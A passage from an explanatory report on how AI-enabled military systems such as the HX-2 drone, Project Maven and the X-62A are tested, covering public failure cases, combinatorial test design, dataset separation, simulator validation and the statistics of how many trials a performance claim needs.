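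| Setting | Reported result | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya | close to 100% | Helsing |
| Ukrainian front, early use | 5 of 14 (36%) | Ukrainian document |
| Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 of 17 (88%) | press report |
| Ukrainian front, later use | about 70% of missions | the developers |
| Ukrainian front, 59th Brigade | about 80% of launches | soldiers, through a state-owned outlet |
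| Portugal, autumn 2026 | 100% | Helsing |

The drone probably improved, but the table cannot show by how much, because the drone, the conditions and the way of counting all changed between rows. The Portuguese trials included moving targets and complete loss of satellite navigation, but the early complaint from the front was about a different problem, jamming that broke the radio link to the operator. Helsing's own figures may be the most informative comparison, because a company has little reason to understate its success in combat. Its developers' figure of 70% in combat is well below the near-perfect scores it reports from trials.

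In November 2026 the HX-2 and a competing drone, Stark's Virtus, passed live-fire trials for the German armed forces. The trials examined whether the drones reliably hit designated targets and whether their warheads worked (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). Germany's procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many succeeded. The trials focused on the final approach and the explosion, so the results provide little information about the earlier problems with the catapult and the radio link. The HX-2 has not yet completed its qualification for service, although the German army plans to begin equipping its brigade in Lithuania in 2027.

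### The Air Force's target-recognition experiment

A US Air Force experiment is a much clearer example of a learned component failing. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it publicly in 2021, and the news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. At first, the experimental program's data came from one sensor, which viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time on the new data, although Simpson said "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

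The 90% figure is the program's confidence in its answers, and the 25% is its accuracy in the changed conditions. Simpson did not give its accuracy in the original conditions, so the experiment is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of how much accuracy fell. An analyst who used the confidence scores to decide which answers to check would have missed most of the errors.

Simpson said the poor result was "not the algorithm's fault" because the Air Force had trained it on the wrong examples. This is plausible, because Shaya's radar networks also did much worse at unfamiliar angles. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in the Air Force experiment, so it is unclear which change hurt performance. Bad training data would still be a fault in the learned component, because the component's behaviour comes from that data. Better data may be hard to find,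 because photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much scarcer than photographs of pedestrians.

The poor score came from a test, and Defense One did not describe any use in the field. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored roughly 25% "in real conditions", which makes an experiment sound like a failure in operations. The case is useful as evidence because testers found the weakness by changing the sensor and the viewpoint, which they can do before a system reaches a unit.

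### Project Maven's image recognition

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in images from drones and satellites. A week after combat trials began, its software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Bloomberg published lower figures in 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent's account of them, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time across various types of imagery, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30%.

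The later result does not mean that the software got worse, because telling a vehicle from a building is easier than picking out a tank, and the later test used several kinds of imagery. The comparison with soldiers is more useful because it roughly indicates how hard the task was. The soldiers missed or misidentified about one tank in six, so a fair standard for the software would be well below 100%, but the software still scored 24 points lower than they did.

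The snow figure is a rare published example of accuracy in a single condition. A commander who expected 60% accuracy from Maven in a snowy month would get 30%. The Kyiv Independent gives no figure for soldiers' accuracy in snow, so part of the drop might come from images that people would also find difficult. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so a unit cannot work out how many of Maven's alerts will be wrong.

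These percentages describe the learned component alone, but soldiers use Maven as part of a larger process. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. A person who checks proposals can reject a false alert, but will not notice a missed tank without searching the images again. The exercise's success is weak evidence of accuracy, because software that finds 60% of tanks will often find the one in a demonstration.

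Better image recognition would not prevent every targeting error. The Decoder describes a Los Angeles Times investigation into a strike on a school. American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. The Times investigation linked the error to ageing target databases, not to a detector that mistook one object for another.

### The Navy's drone boats

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. The idled boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next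 morning.

In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and of misleading guidance from Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Anduril replied to this and other bad press in a long public statement, which Chomsky summarises in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote. It argued that large integration events combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to appear. It acknowledged that a software fault had left several boats needing a tow, and said that engineers had fixed the fault before testing resumed.

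None of these accounts mentions a boat that failed to recognise something, or attributes the fault to a learned component. Rejected inputs and a faulty configuration suggest a problem in how programs exchanged commands. The automatic stop may have worked as designed. A dozen boats drifting together at night after a bad command can endanger other ships. A test with a single boat, where such a stop is only a nuisance, would probably not have revealed that danger.

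The Navy had similar trouble with boats from other makers. During a test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it. Jeans, reporting for Reuters, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed this and an earlier accident on software failures and human error. The problems included communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

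Anduril's defence is strong on the fault itself, because finding such faults before a war is a good reason to hold trials. It is weaker against the sailors' charge that the company had misguided them. The boat trial itself failed, so it is not a case of good test results followed by bad field results.

Anduril's drones in Ukraine come closer to that pattern. The company acknowledged that its Altius attack drone and Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled there early in the war, when jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of 10 to 15%, a range that seems to cover drones in Ukraine generally. Anduril then redesigned the Ghost and says the new version met higher standards in Ukraine and in American government tests of resistance to jamming. As with the HX-2, the reported weakness was in coping with jamming, and Anduril's account gives no evidence of faulty image recognition.

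### Why public cases do not give a failure rate

Testers can use a documented failure to decide which condition to examine, but they need a count of all attempts to work out how often a system fails. Anduril called the incidents Reuters documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. It also said that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed.

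The cases that reach the public are also a skewed sample. A drone that crashes during an exercise makes news, while one that hits its target on an ordinary day usually does not, which makes systems look worse than they are. Companies have an incentive to publicise their best trials, and leaving out the failures has the opposite effect. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

Many of the sources have something to gain. The industry source who told Janes about growing demand for the HX-2 spoke of "our end-users", as a supplier would. When the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24 retold the story in *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*, it attributed the information to sources in Ukraine's defence ministry, which made the information seem more independent. Channel 24 also reported a warning from analysts at Defense Express that such claims are hard to verify. Critics can have something to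 gain too. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that people in the industry were looking for ways to undermine the company.

Much of the remaining evidence is secret. Ukraine refused to discuss the HX-2 results because it does not comment on classified information. Most US government agencies must publish a list of their uses of AI, but the Pentagon does not have to. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO's auditors had to choose their defence examples from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They also found that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including what testing to require in a contract. The people who test a new system may therefore not know about faults already found in another programme.

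## Showing that test conditions stand for conditions of use

Systems performed much worse when there was snow in Maven's images, jamming near the Ukrainian front, or a different sensor in the Air Force experiment. Testers want to find such conditions before a system reaches a unit. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists dozens of things that can vary, from humidity and sun angle to wildlife, bystanders and the enemy's actions, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Testers can therefore test only a sample of them and have to argue that it represents the operating domain.

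### Factors, levels and combinations

The argument starts with a list of factors, which are conditions that might change the result. Testers then choose a few levels for each factor. For the invented surveillance drone and its claim about temperate farmland by day, the list might look like this:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, overcast, rain |
| Height above ground | 200 m, 350 m, 500 m |
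| Terrain | open field, hedgerows, light woodland |
| Vehicle | tank, troop carrier, self-propelled gun |
| Concealment | none, cut branches, net |
| Decoys nearby | none, one, several |
| Jamming of the radio link | none, intermittent, continuous |
| Operator | newly trained, experienced, at the end of a long shift |

To choose useful levels, testers need some idea of where performance changes quickly, as it did in light fog in the experiment described earlier. They also cannot control the weather, so if a two-week exercise stays dry, it will produce no data for the rain conditions in the plan.

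The list should come with a record of the conditions it leaves out. The drone's testers can ignore night, snow and fog because the claim excludes them. Season and dirt on the camera lens are within the claim, so the record should explain why they matter less than the eight factors in the table. Gaps in coverage are common across American weapons testing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists poor coverage of the operational environment, including the arctic and the tropics, among the usual reasons for approving a test plan only with conditions.

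Eight factors with three levels each give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. At four flights a day, flying each combination once would take about four and a half years. Combinatorial testing needs fewer flights because it covers every combination of levels for any few factors, rather than for all eight together. In its most common form, pairwise testing, every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor.

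A smaller example shows how this works. Suppose there are only three factors with two levels each: clear or rain, field or woodland, and bare vehicle or net. They make eight combinations, but four flights cover every pair:

- clear, field, bare
- clear, woodland, net
- rain, field, net
- rain, woodland, bare

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. The eight factors in the drone's table make 28 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 252 combinations to cover. One flight covers 28 of them, and a well-chosen set of 15 flights covers them all.

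Pairwise testing can miss faults that need three conditions at once. In the same small example, none of the four flights has a netted vehicle in woodland in the rain, so a detector that fails only on that combination would pass every flight. The full table has 1,512 three-way combinations, and 15 flights can include at most 840 of them, or 56%. About 50 flights would cover them all, but would still miss some faults that need four conditions at once.

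*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes that interactions between a few parameters account for most software failures. Testers of ordinary software therefore accept the risk of missing failures that occur only when many conditions combine. It is less certain that this pattern holds for a learned component. For example, whether a detector detects a tank may depend on contrast, which rain, shade, netting and height each reduce a little. The detector might still find the tank under any two of these conditions but miss it under all four.

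Even complete pairwise coverage provides little evidence of a success rate. A pair may appear in only one or two flights, and coverage doesn't determine how many trials are needed to estimate a rate. The design also gives each level roughly the same share of flights, so testers have to reweight the results to match how often conditions occur in the field before they can predict an overall score.

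The Department of Defense recommends choosing the sample in stages. Testers first run large, cheap batches of trials on single components to learn where the system fails and where it succeeds easily. They then use the expensive flights to test conditions between those extremes, where they learn the most from each result. This finds a system's limits well, but a score from flights chosen for their difficulty will usually understate performance in ordinary use.

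### Who may see which data

A test of the model alone uses stored data instead of flights, and testers have to control both who has seen the data and what conditions it covers. The Department of Defense distinguishes four kinds of dataset in Manual 5000.101, its rules for the operational testing of AI.

| Dataset | Use | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | developers fit the model to it | developers and testers |
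| Validation | developers check learning and tune the training settings | developers and testers |
| Test | developers and testers assess the finished model | developers and testers |
| Independent test | testers evaluate operational performance | testers only |

Validation data come from the same population as the training data, and test data may too. A good score on either may therefore show only that the model works on data like those it was trained on. An independent test set has to represent operational conditions and draw on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning. It also has to allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, such as a corrupted video frame. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both, and it should grow over time.

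Test data is kept secret from developers, but testers need to see the developers' data to tell whether their own examples are new. The manual therefore makes the program manager responsible for giving testers access to training data, and calls on test organisations to help write that access into contracts. The program manager and the test organisations also appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data.

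The wording is imprecise in places. Under one paragraph, developers and testers share the "test datasets", but under another, test organisations must withhold them. The second requirement presumably covers only the independent sets, but a supplier could argue otherwise, so a contract should specify which set is meant.

### Measuring whether the data are adequate

The manual suggests measuring adequacy by how far the test data differ from the training data and by how closely the combinations of features in the data match those in the operational environment. It sets no formula or pass mark for either measure, but testers can calculate both using combinatorial coverage.

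*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of all valid combinations of a given size that appear in a dataset. "Valid" excludes impossible ones, such as a drone with no radio link whose link is jammed. To compare two datasets, the paper uses set difference coverage:

set difference coverage = combinations in the test data but not in the training data ÷ combinations in the test data

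The result is 0 if the model has already met every combination in the test, and 1 if it has met none of them.

Suppose the drone's developers trained on clear and overcast weather over all three kinds of terrain, which makes six pairs of weather and terrain. The independent test set contains five pairs: clear over fields, overcast over fields, overcast over woodland, rain over fields and rain over hedgerows. The two pairs with rain are new, so the set difference is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. That looks like a reasonable mixture of familiar and new conditions.

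Suppose a brigade will fly in all three kinds of weather, but only over hedgerows and woodland. It will meet six pairs of weather and terrain, and the test set contains two of them. Replacing the test data in the formula with the brigade's conditions, and the training data with the test data, gives 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, so two-thirds of those pairs are absent from the test. A test set can therefore be suitably different from the training data and still be a poor match for the field, so testers need both measures.

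These figures record only whether a combination is present, so a single image of a tank in rainy woodland counts as much as a thousand. Somebody must also label each image with its weather, terrain and so on, and the figures leave out any feature without a label. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* cites earlier work in which datasets with greater coverage produced better models. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) describes how researchers answered critics of the method with experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Digits are much simpler than vehicles under camouflage nets, so good coverage of labelled conditions is better evidence that the testing was broad than that the system will work.

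The manual has not changed since December 2024, according to the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which lists changes to other manuals up to July 2026. It may soon be revised, because DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its test policy and manuals. It may already have less force in practice. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The dataset rules are department policy, so the board could apparently waive them.

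### Accepting a simulator for a stated use

Simulators let testers try combinations that are too rare, dangerous or expensive to fly. Some run faster than real time, and the Department of Defense describes using them to put an autonomous system through trillions of scenarios. Before such results can count in an operational test, the simulator must go through three steps. Verification establishes that programmers built the simulator they intended to build. Validation establishes how closely it represents the real world for the intended purpose. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that purpose. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.102* (2024), a companion to the AI manual, sets the procedures.

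A simulator that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another. A developer might use a simple model of rain to find software crashes, where the appearance of the raindrops hardly matters, but the same model would be worthless for estimating recall in rain. DOT&E's guidance on simulation therefore ties accreditation to a specific intended use and has the operational test agency make its own assessment. DOT&E also wants testers to validate the whole simulated system, since accurate models of a camera, an aircraft and a landscape may give inaccurate results when combined.

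Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) give a civil example in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. They are building a simulation of British airspace to train and test AI air traffic controllers. They distinguish accuracy, which is how closely the simulation's output matches recorded data, from fidelity, which is how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything relevant is missing. Their simulation covers high-altitude civil traffic over England and Wales, and simplifies the lower airspace used by aircraft climbing from and descending to the major London airports. It might predict cruising flights accurately but still be unsuitable for testing how a controller handles arrivals. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that it is good enough even for its intended uses.

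To validate a simulator, testers run the same conditions in simulation and in the field and compare the results. The Department of Defense advises them to compare the spread as well as the average. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone's detector will first report a tank at 900 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 50 metres. Live flights also average 900 metres, but with a standard deviation of 250 metres. If an alert closer than 600 metres comes too late to be useful, the simulator predicts almost no late alerts, while in the field about one in nine would be late, assuming a normal distribution.

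Live and simulated results usually disagree because the simulator's models or assumptions are flawed. Testers then repair the simulator and rerun the large batches of simulated trials. The risk is similar to that of tuning a detector to its test set. If engineers adjust the simulator until it reproduces ten live flights, that agreement is little evidence that it would match other flights, so they need to hold some flights back for a final check.

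Validating a simulation depends on live data, but testers most want simulation for conditions in which they have none. The AI manual calls for simulation to support the testing of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Engineers can check a simulated missile against live shots on a clear day, but they have far less to check it against when the scenario involves a secret enemy jammer, because both the jammer's behaviour and the missile's response are partly guesses. Running the simulation more times reduces random error but does not correct a wrong model of the jammer. DOT&E reports that rival countries develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, detailed models, and that recent programmes for shipboard electronic warfare had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated.

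The Pentagon sometimes enforces the standard. In a memo published by Inside Defense, J. Michael Gilmore, a former director of operational testing, wrote that he needed to understand simulated data as well as any other test data, and to have the same confidence in them. In the 2025 financial year, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy, in both cases because the programme had too few resources to validate and accredit its simulations. It approved 87 test plans that year, many with conditions.

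Synthetic images raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The manual allows them in the independent test set if test plans clearly identify them. As in the fog experiment, a model may do well partly because the same software produced its training and test images. Testers can check for this by scoring the model separately on real and synthetic images of the same conditions. Where they have no real images, a good score on synthetic ones shows mainly that the model can handle images from that simulator.

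### From simulator to aircraft: the X-62A

Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is the best-known American attempt to move a machine-learning pilot from simulation into a real aircraft. In August 2020 its AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how four teams loaded their software into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft, in December 2022. The aircraft made several flights over several days with a safety pilot on board.

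Before flying, the teams tested the software in simulation alone and then with real hardware connected to a simulation, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). DARPA skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The programme's manager reported no major problems in the air but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA did not explain.

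The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, and the programme went from installing the AI pilots to the first dogfights against a human in less than a year, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flew. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. The AI pilots also had to stay within the boundaries of real airspace, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory.

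The 100,000 lines of changes show that the system tested at the end was very different from the one that first flew. A safe flight in December 2022 is therefore weak evidence about the later software, unless someone checked that the changes did not affect the relevant behaviour. The line count does not measure how wrong the simulator was, because some changes may have corrected mismatches with the real aircraft, while others may have added safety limits or prepared for harder manoeuvres.

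*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a smaller project in the kind of detail that DARPA left out. A small aircraft's controller learned in simulation, by trial and error, to fly into a target. The first real flights went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the problem was the controller or the system that located the target. They replaced the real target with a virtual one and gave the controller its position directly. The controller could then intercept the target, which suggested that the locating system was the weak part.

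The flights still differed from the simulation in several ways. The researchers had trained the controller on 40 to 50 position updates per second, but earlier flights supplied only 10 to 20. Each simulated run ended when the aircraft reached the target, whereas the real aircraft flew through the virtual target and the controller then sometimes turned hard to find it again, a situation that training had not covered. Approaches from behind worked best in simulation, but other angles were not necessarily worse in the real flights. This last difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only six flights against a stationary target and eight against a moving one. The findings about the update rate and the behaviour after a pass are clearer because their causes are known.

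The controller was trained and tested in the same simulator, so the simulator's errors could affect both training and testing. The four-part division of datasets does not fit such a system well, and Manual 5000.101 does not apply to reinforcement learning, which the controller used.

The X-62A flights support the fairly narrow claim that learned software can control a full-sized fighter through hard manoeuvres without breaking the norms of safe flight. In December 2022 the opponents and weapons were simulated. Later the aircraft flew against a real F-16, but the 2025 paper on training environments points out that the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The flights therefore offer little evidence on whether an AI pilot could find an enemy who was hiding, jamming or trying something new.

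### An enemy who thinks

Critics can object that no peacetime range, however well equipped, reproduces such an enemy. Ranges have physical limits. DOT&E considers live testing across all combat scenarios infeasible and lists many shortages. The Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to play the enemy in tests of air defences, the Navy needs a moving target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and ranges need more transmitters to imitate the crowded radio spectrum of a modern war. In its 2025 reports, DOT&E assessed the testing of 26 systems and judged it inadequate or only partly adequate for ten, in some cases because range or instrument limits had prevented realistic tests.

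More equipment would not fully answer the objection, because an enemy looks for a system's weaknesses and can spend months doing so after capturing a drone. Safety rules also limit what an opposing team may try on a test range, and a combinatorial design cannot include a tactic that nobody has invented yet.

Defenders of testing reply that red teams, groups whose job is to make the system fail, can narrow the gap between test conditions and conditions of use. The AI manual requires survivability tests to include data poisoning, which corrupts the data used to build or test a model, and evasion, which deceives the finished system. The tests must also include attempts to draw information out of the system by interrogation and extraction. A red team may even have an advantage over a real enemy. If it can read the model's coefficients, it can search for weaknesses directly, while an enemy without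 a captured copy has to guess. A system that survives such a search has passed a severe test, but only of the methods the team tried.

Combat data help because they record what an enemy did. The manual tells testers to document unexpected outcomes in operations, and DOT&E plans to use more data from systems already in service. Helsing says it drew on combat experience to modernise the HX-2. But a drone lost behind enemy lines may send back little data on why it failed, so the most important failures may be the least well recorded. The data also describe one enemy at one time, so results against Russian jamming may be a poor guide to performance against another country's jamming.

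The objection is strongest against a single success rate for "combat", because nobody knows how often an enemy will use each tactic. It is weaker against a result that names the tactic and the date. For the invented drone, testers might report 90% recall for uncovered vehicles, 60% for vehicles under the nets that the opposing unit used in June, and no result yet for inflatable decoys.

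## How many trials a performance claim needs

Recall of 60% for vehicles under nets could come from finding three vehicles out of five or 300 out of 500. The second result is much better evidence, and testers can calculate how much better. They can also calculate how many trials a claim needs, which is often far more than an exercise provides.

### The range around a success rate

A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The calculation starts from the binomial formula. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k successes in n trials is:

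P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A Ukrainian document recorded 5 hits in 14 attempts for the HX-2, which gives a 95% interval of about 13% to 65% for the hit rate. The lower end is the hit rate at which five or more hits would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the binomial formula itself. The common shortcut based on a bell curve is unreliable for so few trials.

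At 95% confidence, the result rules out hit rates above 65%, including the near-perfect rates that Helsing reported from its trials. But the interval is too wide to distinguish a drone that hits one time in five from one that hits three times in five, and a commander would use the two very differently. The result also doesn't show what caused the misses.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how reliable the method is over many uses, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, explains that if researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

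Two intervals can overlap even when the results clearly differ. The HX-2 later hit 15 of 17 targets under jamming, which gives an interval of 64% to 99% that just overlaps the earlier one. But if the true hit rate had been the same on both occasions, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Testers who want to know whether two results differ should compare the results directly instead of checking whether their intervals overlap.

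Intervals narrow slowly as trials accumulate. Halving the width takes about four times as many trials.

| Vehicles found | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 56% to 99.7% |
| 36 of 40 | 90% | 76% to 97% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% | 89.4% to 90.6% |

None of these results supports the invented drone's claim of at least 90% recall, because every interval includes rates below 90%. To show that its true recall is at least 90%, the detector has to score higher than that in the test. Since the claim sets only a minimum, testers can put the whole 5% risk on the lower side of the interval. With 500 independent trials, the detector needs 462 finds, or 92.4%.

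Some claims are about the size of an error, such as the claim that the drone reports a vehicle's position to within 20 metres. Textbook intervals for average errors often assume that the errors follow a bell curve. The Department of Defense warns that the errors of learned models often do not follow one, and that extreme outliers are not unusual. Testers can avoid the assumption by counting the share of reports that fall within 20 metres and using the binomial formula again.

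### Trials without a failure

The calculation is shorter when every trial succeeds. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want n to be large enough that a system this bad would probably fail at least once. For 95% confidence, they set its chance of passing every trial to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

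For a failure rate of 5%, this gives 58.4, so testers need 59 trials without a failure. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ p. The required number depends on the confidence level as well as the failure rate:

| Claimed failure rate | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5% | 14 trials | 59 trials | 90 trials |
| below 1% | 69 trials | 299 trials | 459 trials |
| below 0.1% | 693 trials | 2,995 trials | 4,603 trials |

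Kalra and Paddock note that 95% and 99% are widely used confidence levels, but the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. A supplier who advertises "demonstrated 95% reliability" may therefore have run 14 trials or 90, depending on the confidence level, and a buyer should ask how many.

A test can allow some failures if it has more trials. To support a claim of at least 90% recall at 95% confidence, a detector must find all of 29 vehicles, miss at most one of 46, or miss at most two of 61. Testers have to choose one of these plans before they start. Suppose they plan for 29 vehicles, see one miss and decide to continue to 46. A detector with a true recall of exactly 90% now has about a 7% chance of passing, because it has had two chances to pass. The Department of Defense recommends sequential testing, in which each stage builds on earlier results. This can save many trials,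 but the plan has to state the stopping rules in advance and account for checking the data repeatedly.

False alarms need a different calculation because the claim limits them per flying hour. If they occur independently at an average of two per hour, the chance of having none in 90 minutes is about 5%, so 90 minutes without a false alarm would support the claim of no more than two per hour. But false alarms tend to come in bursts, for instance when the drone passes a farmyard full of tractors, which makes 90 minutes without one weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

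### Ten thousand frames from twenty flights

Video frames break the assumption of independence even more badly. If the detector misses a tank in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, taken a moment later from almost the same angle. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in each household. They correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

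Here m is the number of frames per flight, and r is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same flight. r is 0 when one frame's result gives no information about another's, and 1 when the detector is either right on every frame of a flight or wrong on all of them. Dividing the total number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would carry the same information.

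Suppose testers have 10,000 frames from 20 flights, 500 from each, and the within-flight correlation r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so the 10,000 frames provide as much information as about 196 independent ones. With a measured recall of 90%, the margin of error grows from about 0.6 percentage points to about 4.

| Correlation within a flight (r) | Design effect | Equivalent independent frames |
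|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 1,669 |
| 0.1 | 50.9 | 196 |
| 0.3 | 150.7 | 66 |
| 1 | 500 | 20 |

Taking more frames per flight adds little information. If the testers double the frame rate and r stays at 0.1, their 20,000 frames carry as much information as about 198 independent ones. If they instead fly 20 more flights at the original frame rate, that figure rises to about 393. A large dataset from a few flights may therefore support only a modest claim.

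Testers estimate r by comparing how much results vary between flights with how much they vary within flights. An estimate from only 20 flights is rough, so a cautious analyst would try several values. It is often simpler to define a trial that more closely matches the claim. For the invented drone, a trial could be one vehicle passing through the camera's view, scored as found or missed. Vehicles that appear during the same flight still share its weather, light and operator, so some correlation remains.

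A long run without failures can be especially misleading when trials are correlated. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a classifier that monitors a self-driving car. They compared a model with independent results to one in which each result could influence the next. With independent results, every further success raised confidence in the classifier. When they allowed for some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero as successes accumulated. A very long run of successes may mean that the classifier is excellent or that all the trials took place in similar, easy conditions, and assessors cannot tell which from the run alone.

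### Two ways to be wrong about a pass mark

Testers who use a pass mark can wrongly accept a system that performs worse than claimed, or wrongly reject one that meets the claim. Suppose an exercise presents 40 vehicles and the detector passes if it finds at least 36, or 90%. A stricter rule might require all 40.

| True recall | Chance of finding at least 36 of 40 | Chance of finding all 40 |
|---|---|---|
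| 80% | 8% | 0.01% |
| 85% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 63% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 13% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 45% |

The 36-vehicle mark matches the claim, but a detector with 85% recall would pass it about a quarter of the time, and one with exactly the promised 90% would fail it more than a third of the time. A bad detector would almost never pass the stricter mark, but a detector with 95% recall would fail it seven times in eight. A mark of 39 would not meet the usual standard either, since a detector with 90% recall would pass about 8% of the time.

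With 40 vehicles, testers can reduce one error only by increasing the other, so reducing both takes more trials. If they want to accept a detector with 90% recall no more than 5% of the time, and one with 95% recall at least 90% of the time, they need about 240 independent vehicles, or six exercises of 40.

The buyer and the supplier have opposite interests in setting the pass mark, since a lenient mark gives the buyer more bad systems and a strict one rejects more of the supplier's good ones. Kalra and Paddock call accepting a bad system dangerous in their setting, where it means concluding that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers when they are not. Rejecting a good reconnaissance drone can also be dangerous if the unit then has to send soldiers to look. The parties should therefore base the pass mark on the consequences of each error and agree on it before anyone sees the results.

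In its manual for testing AI, the US Department of Defense says that testing may include expanding the independent test set so that it covers the operational space "with statistical significance". The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no confidence level, so each programme has to choose and defend its own.

### Results by condition, and the best of many

Splitting results by condition can reveal weaknesses, but it leaves fewer trials for each condition. Suppose ten of the 40 vehicles were under nets, and the detector found seven of those and 29 of the other 30. The overall recall of 90% doesn't show that nets may be a problem. But seven out of ten gives an interval of 35% to 93%, so the nets may hide most vehicles or make little difference. Testers should treat this result as a reason to test more netted vehicles.

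Salako and Muhammad tie each claim to an "operational slice", a set of conditions narrow enough to treat as stable. One of their examples specifies the road type, light, weather, speed range and software version. Narrow slices make a success rate easier to interpret, but each slice needs its own trials. If testers apply the zero-failure rule to each slice separately, a claim of 90% recall across 20 slices requires 29 failure-free trials per slice, or 580 in total.

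Even 580 trials are too few if testers want to claim that all 20 slices meet the standard, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly approving any of them. They can divide that risk by 20, allowing 0.25% for each slice. Each slice then needs 57 failure-free trials, which raises the total to 1,140.

Reporting only the best-scoring condition is much worse. If a detector has a true recall of 80% in every condition and testers try it on ten vehicles in each of 20 conditions, it has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of finding all ten in any given condition. It has about a 90% chance of a perfect score in at least one of the 20. The supplier could then advertise "100% recall in light woodland" without inventing any data. The zero-failure rule would overstate the evidence for that claim because it assumes that testers chose the condition before seeing the scores.

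The same effect can produce false weaknesses. If testers check 24 independent groups for an unusually low score, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, they have a 71% chance of flagging at least one group even when the system performs equally well on all of them. They can guard against both mistakes by listing the groups before the test and publishing all the results. If a group still has a surprising score, new trials on that group will usually show whether the effect is real.

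### Failures too rare to count

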